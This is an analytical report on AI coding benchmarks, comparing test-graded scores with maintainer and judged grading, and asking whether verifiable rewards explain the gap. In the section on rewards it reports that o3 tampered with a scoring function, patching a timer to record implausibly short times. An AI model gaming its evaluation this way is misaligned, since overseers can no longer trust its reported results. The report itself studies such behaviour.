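# Progress on software tasks without executable tests, compared with test-graded coding

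## Two ways of grading software work, and the claim about rewards

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a code repository, open and edit files, and run commands until it submits a change. Since 2023, researchers have measured these agents mainly by running tests on the code they submit, and on that measure AI systems have improved very quickly. But tests don't cover much of what software engineers do. Engineers also review each other's changes, reorganise code without altering its behaviour, choose an architecture, and decide whether a working change is good enough to add to the project. It is much less clear how fast AI systems have improved at this work. If they have improved more slowly, one explanation is that developers train models on rewards that a program can compute, and there is no such reward for good design.

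### How tests grade an agent

An executable test is a program that runs the submitted code and reports pass or fail. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way of grading agents with such tests, using public records from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. Users of a project report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Someone then answers with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

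OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of these tasks, from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the repository as it stood before the repair. It has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value on this input, and submit a patch (a list of lines to add and remove). The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code; here the test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the user's input. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, so a repair that breaks something else does not count. The agent sees neither set, and it resolves the task only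 if every test passes.

Finding the code to change is a large part of the difficulty. The codebases that Jimenez and colleagues used average 438,000 lines, and the golden patch (the original human change that maintainers merged) edits about 33 lines on average.

Nothing besides the tests enters the score. A patch that copies the same block of code into three places, or leaves the documentation out of date, scores exactly as well as a tidy one if both pass. There is also a selection effect in the way researchers build these benchmarks. Every task comes from a change for which somebody wrote tests, and METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 points out that such issues may be more clearly scoped than ordinary ones. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.)

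### How the same result becomes a reward

A pass or a fail is also all that reinforcement learning needs. In this kind of training the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices behind high-scoring attempts become more likely. With tests as the scorer, the reward $r_i$ for attempt $y_i$ is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. In a common version of the method, the parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

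$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the task, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and $\bar r$ is the average reward over the $k$ attempts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the `kernS` bug and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing attempt a weight of −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

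A checkable reward is one that a program computes, whether from tests or from a known answer. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR is attractive because tests run quickly, can be reused on every attempt, and need no human reviewer, so a developer can grade a very large number of attempts.

Under this formula, two passing patches for the same task get the same weight no matter how much a maintainer would prefer one, so training does not directly encourage or discourage anything the tests ignore. Sometimes the agent finds a way to score without doing the work. OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports METR's finding that o3, when asked to speed up code, tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by patching the timer to record an implausibly short time.

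Training on tests teaches more than how to pass tests, though. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks like those in SWE-bench also teaches agents strategies for exploring a codebase and planning a change. Reviewing code and planning a refactoring (a change to the structure of code that leaves its behaviour alone) also require finding one's way around a large codebase. Some of the benefit should therefore carry over to work that no test grades, but how much would have to be measured.

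Developers disclose little about the mix of rewards they use. OpenAI says it trained the o-series models with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", but this description does not specify how much of the reward came from running code.

### Test-graded, answer-key and judged tasks

A program can score many software tasks that have no executable test, so dividing software work into tasks that tests can grade and tasks that only people can grade is too coarse.

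The comparison requires three classes of software task. In a test-graded task, the score depends only on whether executable tests pass. In an answer-key task, there is nothing to execute, and a program compares the model's choice with a recorded correct choice. In a judged task, a person, or a model standing in for a person, decides how good the work is.

OpenAI's system card includes test-graded, answer-key and judged tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people have checked, is test-graded. So is half of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real freelance jobs. In this half, the individual contributor (IC) tasks, the model writes code, and tests grade it by operating the finished application in a browser. In the other half, the manager tasks, the model reads several freelancers' proposals for the same job and picks one. These are answer-key tasks, because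 a program marks the pick as right if it matches the recorded choice. The 97 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI drew from its own hiring interviews are also answer-key tasks. PaperBench, in which agents replicate published AI research from scratch, is judged. Its graders use rubrics, lists of criteria that break the 20 papers into 8,316 separately gradable parts.

Work that is graded by judgment can still be scored without a person reading each patch. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its grading as a combination of hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists criteria that include style, the standards of the codebase, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the patch stays within its scope. More than 20 open-source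 developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) can in principle apply such a rubric to any number of new patches. The resulting score is automatic, but it rests on an opinion and can be wrong in ways that a crash report cannot.

A developer could train on manager tasks with exactly the update rule above, since a match with the recorded choice is as checkable as a passing test. So if models improve slowly at choosing between proposals, the cause cannot be that a checkable reward is impossible, though it could be that developers have not used one. Fast progress on answer-key tasks would not refute the claim about rewards either. A proper test of the claim requires judged tasks, because only they lack a checkable reward by nature.

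The two classes differ more in how work is graded than in the kind of work. The same bug fix is test-graded when a program runs the tests on it and judged when a maintainer reads it.

### The test-graded record since 2023

SWE-bench Verified was the main benchmark for about a year and a half from August 2024. To create it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each, and removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to score above 80% on it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5 With Enhanced Coding Capabilities*. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, saying that many tests rejected correct fixes and that models had seen solutions in training.

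Its recommended successor was *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. Scale Labs, part of the company behind the benchmark, published the launch scores, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported the top score as of June 2026.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Tasks resolved | Source |
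|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | GPT-4o | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | o3 | 71% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | NDTV Profit |
| September 2025 | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale Labs |
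| June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | The Decoder |

Developers have since replaced all the models behind the scores from 2023 to 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark at the bottom of the table, are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

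Reading the table as a single curve would be misleading, partly in the claim's favour. In 2023, Claude 2 had no tools. A simple retrieval program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt. Later models worked inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model search, edit and try again. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench rose from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. GPT-4o's score doubled simply because people had removed the faulty tasks. Rewards had nothing to do with that early rise. Scaffolds and computing resources still affect recent scores, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns, so a difference of a few points between two laboratories' scores means little.

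The pace of improvement on test-graded work also depends heavily on the benchmark, so anyone claiming that judged work has improved more slowly has to specify which test-graded work they mean. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI dropped it, while the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points over a partly overlapping period of eight months.

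### The claim and its two rivals

The claim about rewards is that checkable rewards drove the past gains in test-graded coding, and that what models learn from such rewards does not fully carry over to work that lacks them. If so, judged work should improve more slowly. The claim needs both parts. Checkable rewards could have driven all the gains in the table, but if training on tests taught general engineering skill that carried over completely, judged work would still have kept up.

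In August 2025, METR researchers wrote that, given the popularity of RLVR, one might expect that AI systems "will perform better on tasks that can be automatically evaluated". This concerns the level of performance at a given time. METR did not commit itself to the further claim that performance on these tasks also improves faster, and allowed that performance on the softer goals "could be improving at a similar pace" while lagging behind.

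One rival explanation is that the gap comes from measurement. Tests can overstate a model's ability because they pass patches that no maintainer would accept. For this reason, METR had people regrade test-passing patches, first in that study and then in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Human grades are limited by inconsistency instead. If two reviewers disagree about the same patch, even a perfect system cannot satisfy both, so there is a highest score it could reach, called the agreement ceiling. Because of this ceiling, a model whose real ability rises steadily will seem to stall on human-graded work.

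The other rival explanation accepts that the gap is real but holds that the judged tasks may simply be harder, and that rewards don't explain the difference. Difficulty alone can produce a gap that large. When SWE-bench Pro appeared, most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best of them scored 23.3% on Pro, and tests graded both. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that frontier agents solve fewer than 30% of its 20 very long tasks, even though automated checks grade the work. Attempts at these tasks average 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

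Another possibility is that the agent lacks information a human colleague would have. OpenAI observes that people wrote issues and pull requests for each other, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. To pass one SWE-bench task from the scikit-learn library, a patch had to emit a warning with the exact wording that contributors had settled on in a pull request discussion the agent could not read. Project conventions about style and documentation can also be invisible to the agent. METR suggested that project-specific prompts with good examples, which would require no new training, might close part of the gap between test scores and human review.

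The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Levels | Rates of gain | Effect of changing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable rewards drove the gains | Models do worse on judged tasks than on test-graded tasks of equal difficulty | The gap widens while developers train mainly on checkable rewards | Rewarding the judged qualities raises them markedly; more training on tests alone does little for them |
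| Measurement | Most of the gap disappears after correction for faulty tests and inconsistent reviewers | Both kinds of work improve alike on a corrected scale, though raw judged scores flatten early | Little real improvement, since there was little real gap |
| Difficulty or missing context | The gap shrinks when tasks match in difficulty and the agent gets the project's conventions | Judged work follows the same path with a delay | Better instructions, or a generally stronger model, help about as much as a new reward |

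A difference in score levels alone therefore can't show whether the claim is true. In the April 2025 results, a version of o3 resolved 71% of SWE-bench Verified, while the o3 launch candidate scored 18% on PaperBench. The best launch candidate on PaperBench, o4-mini, beat the older o1 by one point. These results fit the claim, but they also fit an explanation based on difficulty, because replicating a research paper from scratch is a far bigger job than fixing a typical bug.

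Rates of gain are more informative if the tasks compared are about equally hard and the graders equally consistent, which is seldom the case. The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other also rewarded for the qualities reviewers care about, and having people grade both. A third copy, trained like the first but given a page of project conventions in its prompt, would show how much of any improvement required training. The added reward would have to come from people or model judges, and METR names the reliability of model judges as an important open question. If model judges prove good enough to train on, slow progress on judged work would reflect how developers have trained their models so far, which they could change.

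## The same patches graded by tests and by maintainers

When tests and people grade the same patch, any difference between the results must come from the grading, because the task, model and code are identical. METR has published two studies that use this design. In the first, published in August 2025, METR staff reviewed patches by a single model. In the second, published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed patches by five models released over 15 months. The second study therefore also offers some evidence on whether quality as judged by maintainers has improved more slowly than test scores.

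### One model and eighteen issues

The August 2025 study used 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The people who originally resolved these issues took between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting any visible character, so that an emoji stored as several codes stays whole. It included the function's name and arguments and a link to a related module. The human author wrote 26 tests for the function.

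METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, in a basic scaffold without showing it the tests. The model passed all of the human author's tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff drew one attempt per issue at random, leaving out attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, and reviewed 15 patches by hand. None of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood, and each had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for.

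| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, typing or linting errors (linting is an automatic check for style and common mistakes) | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems, such as brittle or hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% |

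Only 4 of the reviewed patches had passed the tests, so each accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Even if half of this model's test-passing patches were mergeable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four reviewed were unmergeable. The study shows that a passing patch can fall well short of what a project would accept, but four patches are too few to show how often this happens.

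Apart from problems with core functionality, the problems were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. If the same held in a larger sample, rewarding a model for passing tests would do little to select for documentation or readable code. The claim about rewards depends on something like this being true. However, a program can detect most formatting, typing and linting errors, which appeared in three of the four passing patches. A developer could add these checks to the reward without relying on human judgment.

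A patch that can't be merged as it is may still save work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 in every case, to bring a test-passing patch up to standard. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took. For all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. METR describes these estimates as very rough, since its staff made them by comparing each patch with the human one, without consulting the original developers.

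The issues don't seem to have been unusually hard. On METR's other automatically scored tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds about half the time when a task takes a person about an hour, which is close to 38% at 1.3 hours. The staff also read every issue and found none that depended on private discussion, since both projects work in public. The share of acceptable patches fell from 4 in 15 to none because the reviewers held the same code to more requirements.

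### Five models and four maintainers

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models pass the tests about as often on those 95 as on the whole set. The patches came from existing runs of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that passed the tests and 31 of those that failed, for a total of 296.

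The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had got towards something they would merge. The process differed from normal reviewing in two ways. The maintainers did not have a project's usual automatic checks, which do not run on old versions of its code, though they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

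That instruction makes the two studies hard to compare, since all four test-passing patches in the August 2025 study lacked adequate tests. The second study's issues were also smaller, with golden patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August 2025 study. The higher acceptance rates in the second study are therefore not evidence that models had improved.

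The maintainers were not told which patches came from people and which from models, but the blinding was imperfect. AI-written code often has recognisable patterns, and the golden patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have remembered one. The maintainers also saw each issue several times, with a different patch each time. METR found no evidence that this made them harsher or more lenient.

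People who review the same change twice don't always reach the same decision. To measure this, METR mixed 47 golden patches, chosen at random, in with the others. The projects had merged every one of them, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. They mostly wanted small changes to the rest, since they rated about 85% of the golden patches as at least four-fifths of the way to mergeable. If $m$ is the share of a model's patches that maintainers accept, the normalised merge rate is

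$$\tilde m = \frac{m}{0.68},$$

so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all the golden patches pass the tests.

This correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they recognised some golden patches and approved them for that reason, 68% is too high and the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than the normalised one. The 68% figure also comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR leaves out of its error estimates.

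### The gap and its growth

The average gap between the two grades and the difference in their yearly gains depend on the correction and on which patches the comparison includes. A positive number in the table's last column means that test pass rates rose faster than merge rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison by METR | Average gap, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points |
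|---|---|---|
| Normalised, all models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Raw, all models | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Normalised, only models that were the best at their release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Normalised, scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Normalised, Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Normalised, pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in levels is well supported. It appears in all three projects, and in the main comparison it is about nine times its standard error. Even if the true golden rate were 55%, the low end of its margin of error, a gap of about 16 points would remain. Correcting for inconsistent reviewing removes 10.7 points of the raw 34.9-point gap.

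The evidence on rates of gain is much weaker. The main estimate, that merge rates fall behind test scores by 9.6 points a year, is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The estimate drops to 4.1 points without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on this benchmark when it came out. The standard error is then 12.1, so merge rates could be falling behind by 28 points a year or catching up by 20. In scikit-learn, the one project with two reviewers, normalised merge rates rose faster than test scores, though the error is again large. METR treats the slower trend as only suggestive.

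The trend under maintainer grading was still about 10 points a year slower than under the tests when METR used a softer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. This standard can capture progress that a yes-or-no decision misses, such as a patch improving from poor to nearly acceptable.

### Why merge rates rise more slowly when quality stands still

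In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. The merge rate $m$ is then the product of two other quantities,

$$m = p \times c,$$

where $p$ is the share of issues on which the model passes the tests and $c$ is the conditional merge rate, the share of those passing patches that maintainers accept.

Suppose $c$ stays at 50% while the pass rate climbs from 40% to 70%. The merge rate then climbs from 20% to 35%, and the gap between the two rates grows from 20 points to 35. But a passing patch is as likely to be acceptable as before, and both rates have risen by three quarters. When $c$ is constant, the merge rate gains only $c$ times as many points as the pass rate. A slower rise in the merge rate, measured in points per year, therefore doesn't show that the quality of passing patches stood still, let alone that it got worse.

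The published averages are enough for a rough check of whether something like this happened. Writing $p$ and $m$ for the average pass rate and merge rate over the models, in points, the raw and normalised gaps are

$$p - m = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $m \approx 23$ and $p \approx 58$, so maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed. The same subtraction with the two yearly figures, 15.5 and 9.6, gives a gain of about 28 points a year for the tests and 12.5 for raw merges. If that share had stayed at 39%, merges would have gained about 11 points a year, slightly less than they did. On these figures, a constant share would explain roughly the whole difference in yearly gain, although the standard errors leave room for a moderate rise or fall in the share.

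The constant share of passing patches that maintainers accept only partly supports the view that judged work kept pace. If training on tests taught general engineering skill, we would expect that share to rise over time toward the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. The average for the five models shows no such rise.

But the average can also stay flat while acceptance on the same issues rises. As a model passes the tests on more issues, the new ones tend to be harder, and a maintainer might find more to object to in a patch for a hard issue. In the example with 100 issues, suppose the older model passes on 40 and maintainers accept 20 of those patches. The newer model passes on the same 40 and on 30 harder ones. If maintainers accept 24 of its patches for the original 40 issues and 11 for the harder ones, the conditional rate is still 35 out of 70, or 50%, although acceptance on the original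 40 has risen from 50% to 60%. Separating the two effects requires comparing models on issues that all of them passed.

The product formula also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch the tests reject. METR supports this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. However, METR did not pick these patches at random, and according to OpenAI many of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes. If such tests are common, the study undercounts acceptable patches, probably most for the strongest models, because issues with unfair tests make up a larger share of the issues those models still fail.

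### Acceptance and reasons for rejection by model

The number of passing patches rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The table also gives each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Issues passed, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 (32%) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
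| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 (54%) | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 (63%) | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 (64%) | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (66%) | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted the models' passing patches, especially GPT-5's, less often than the golden patches. The normalised gap averages 24.2 points over all five models and 20.6 over the four Claude models. If those averages give each model equal weight, GPT-5's gap is about 39 points. Maintainers must then have accepted a little over a quarter of its passing patches, compared with about 42% for the Claude models together. GPT-5 passed one more issue than Claude Opus 4, so this difference doesn't appear in the test results.

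Among the Claude models alone, the trend lines imply that the conditional merge rate rose from about a third in June 2024 to just under a half in September 2025. That would fit an improvement in general skill, but the estimate comes from the same four models, whose trend has a standard error of 12.1 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. METR sorted the reasons by seriousness, from poor code quality, to breaking other code, to failure of the core functionality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. The merge rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4, but many issues where patches had previously failed the tests now had patches whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code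 quality.

That last step, between May and September 2025, fits poorly with the claim about rewards. The best model's test score rose by just three issues out of 95, while the main improvement was in judged code quality, which the tests do not measure. Anthropic may have rewarded code quality in training, or it may have improved along with other abilities, and METR's data can't distinguish the two.

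Some patches pass the tests but are rejected over core functionality because they don't fix the bug. Better tests would have caught these failures, and a developer could respond by adding such tests to the reward. These rejections therefore support the explanation based on measurement and are little evidence about taste or design. The claim about rewards has to explain the part of the gap that comes from poor style or disregard of project standards.

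The gap between test and maintainer grading looks large when measured in time horizons. METR estimates that grading by tests overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon roughly sevenfold. However, the benchmark's tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths, so estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time can require extrapolating beyond the data. The figures in the maintainers' column also rise and fall from one model to the next. METR also compared how quickly the two horizons double, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to be useful.

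### Whether merge rates were flat in 2025

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* considers only the merge rates and is more pessimistic. It argues that they may have risen in a single step towards the end of 2024, and that the data give no evidence of improvement since early 2025. If so, the constant conditional rate would be irrelevant, because merges would not have risen with test scores during 2025.

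Entropic Thoughts compared three descriptions of the five models' merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step, and a constant. It fitted each description to four of the models, predicted the merge rate of the fifth, and repeated this until every model had been left out once. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant, so the constant predicted best. Entropic Thoughts concludes from this that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

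The square roots of the three errors correspond to typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 points, so all three descriptions predict poorly and the best is only about 1.4 points better than the worst. If a constant did describe the whole period, there would also have been no step in late 2024, which is more than the author wants to conclude. Maintainers would have found no more acceptable patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed the tests half as often.

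The models' release dates put the rising line at a disadvantage against the constant, which has no slope to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and the other four followed between February and September 2025. Predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore means fitting a line to four models released within seven months and extending it eight months back, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

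Suppose merge rates had risen in exact proportion to test passes, from about 12% of issues to 26%. With 95 issues per model, chance alone shifts each merge rate by about four points. The expected squared error is then roughly 0.005 for the line and 0.006 for the constant. So even if merges had doubled, the line and the constant would be almost equally likely to have the lower error, and differences in coding style between the models would add noise. The method can detect a strong enough trend. Applied to the test passes of the same five models, it gives an error of about 0.003 for the line and 0.026 for the constant. But merge rates are lower and change by fewer points, and five of them are too few to distinguish slow growth from none.

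Critics of the post also objected to mixing companies and types of model. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in the sample, came out late, and did badly with maintainers, so it lowers the end of any trend line. Without it, the normalised merge rate of the Claude models rises by about 24 points a year, only about 4 points a year less than their test scores. Excluding an inconvenient model after seeing the results is also bad practice, but a series of models from one company is a better guide to change over time than a series that switches companies, and that reason for excluding GPT-5 doesn't depend on the results.

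In Entropic Thoughts' newsletter *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), published the same month as METR's study, the author admits to a habit of calling a slight upward trend no trend. Either description of these data is defensible. The blog post does show that METR's merge rates are not clear evidence of improvement during 2025, but its stronger conclusion, that models had stopped improving at programming, does not follow. Maintainers also found better code quality in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which counts against that conclusion.

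### Single attempts, better prompts and newer models

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after review, as happened with the golden patches. Many of the rejected patches might become acceptable if a model revised them in response to the same comments, particularly where the only complaint was about style. METR also thinks better prompting could probably resolve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. All the patches came from a single scaffold, in which the models tended to score below the figures their developers report.

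If instructions or one round of comments closed most of the gap, missing context would explain the gap better than missing rewards. METR tried neither, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects the gap to matter less than it appears to. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold difference closes fast. At that pace, a sevenfold difference in time horizon is a delay of 8 to 17 months, or a little under three doublings. This depends on the horizon measured by maintainers doubling about as fast as the one measured by tests, and METR's data were too noisy to show whether it does.

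Results from newer models would help to settle this, but the most recent model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 came out before METR published, and many programmers considered them a clear improvement. METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, includes no later study in which maintainers grade patches by newer models. An exact repeat on SWE-bench Verified would also be harder to interpret now, because OpenAI considers the benchmark increasingly contaminated. A model that saw the golden patch in training could pass the tests and satisfy the maintainer by reproducing it from memory.

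The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a Cognition benchmark in which maintainers write the grading criteria in advance. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would reject the patch for failing. Other patches receive a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Models from 2026 still fell well short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks.

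In one task, the agent has to add a function for printing warnings to a C++ project and use it everywhere the project prints one. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves identically either way, so a test of its behaviour would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker. The agent's prompt included the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style, but these general instructions were not enough here, though none of them mentioned multi-line warnings.

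FrontierCode can't replace METR's comparison, however. Programs and model judges apply its criteria, and no maintainer reads the patches. Cognition also develops coding agents itself. Its launch results include no separate test-only score for the same patches, so a conditional merge rate can't be calculated from them. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 of the benchmark "Not enough info", and Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0. The launch scores come from a single date, so they show the level models had reached in mid-2026 but not how fast they were improving.

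## Writing code and choosing between proposals in freelance work

METR's studies grade the same patch in two ways, whereas OpenAI's SWE-Lancer compares two kinds of work, writing the code for a freelance job (the IC half) and choosing between freelancers' proposals for one (the manager half). Both halves come from one company's product, so differences in codebase or type of software can't explain a gap in scores between them.

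### One task of each kind

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 tasks from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that paid a total of $1 million. The tasks range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, all for the open-source code of Expensify, which makes an expense-reporting app. OpenAI publicly released part of the collection as SWE-Lancer Diamond, and the scores developers report come from that part.

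In an invented example of the format, a user of the app changes an expense from $40 to $60 and returns to the expense list, which still shows $40 until the page reloads.

In the IC version, the model receives the codebase from before the repair and the text of the issue, which includes the steps to reproduce the bug and the behaviour the user wanted. It has to discover that the list displays a saved copy of each amount, and change the code so that saving an edit also updates the copy. The grading program then applies the patch, starts the app, and uses Playwright, a library for controlling a browser, to change the amount, return to the list and read the amount shown. If the list shows $60 and the other tests pass, the model succeeds. The model never sees these tests, which professional engineers wrote by hand, with reviewers checking each set three times. Because the tests use the app as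 a customer would, they are less likely than SWE-bench's tests to reject a working fix over a detail of its wording, but like SWE-bench's tests, they don't detect messy code.

In the manager version, the model gets the issue, the old codebase and the proposals that freelancers made in the original discussion. One freelancer would reload the whole list every time somebody opens it. Another would update the saved copy whenever the user saves an edit. A third misdiagnoses the bug as a server problem and wants to change what the server sends. Reloading the list would fix the bug but slow down every visit, so a careful manager would probably hire the freelancer who wants to update the copy. The program gives one point for that choice and none for either of the others, even though reloading would also work. It doesn't grade the model's reasons.

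Choosing well between proposals takes some of the same skill as repairing the bug, because the model has to find the cause before it can tell which proposals address it. The model also has to judge side effects and maintainability, which the browser tests don't measure. The manager's recorded choice may also depend on things outside the files, such as trust in a particular freelancer.

OpenAI also reports results in dollars. In both halves, it credits the model with the full amount the client paid the freelancer who did the job. A correct choice therefore "earns" as much as writing the code would have, even though nobody paid the manager that amount for choosing. The dollar totals for the manager half are a way of weighting tasks and a poor measure of what the choices were worth.

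### The published pairs

Most of the scores that cover both halves of the benchmark date from early 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported scores for GPT-4.5 and deep research, its web-browsing research agent, in the GPT-4.5 system card. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, which documents a version of the benchmark in a public collection of evaluation software, quotes GPT-4o's scores from the original paper. The scores for o1 and o4-mini come from the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*.

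In July 2025, OpenAI replaced the dataset. The new version no longer needs an internet connection, which had been a major source of variation between runs, and it fixes several faults that had affected the dollar results. The maximum payout fell from $500,800 to $453,800. OpenAI then revised the o3 and o4-mini card, averaging three runs per model where the April text had used one attempt per problem. The table's coding figures for o3 come from this revision, and all the others come from the original dataset.

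| Model | IC tasks | Manager tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 37% |
| o1 | slightly below GPT-4.5 | slightly below GPT-4.5; $137,125 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20%; $41,625 | 44%; $144,500 |
| Deep research | about 46% | about 51% |
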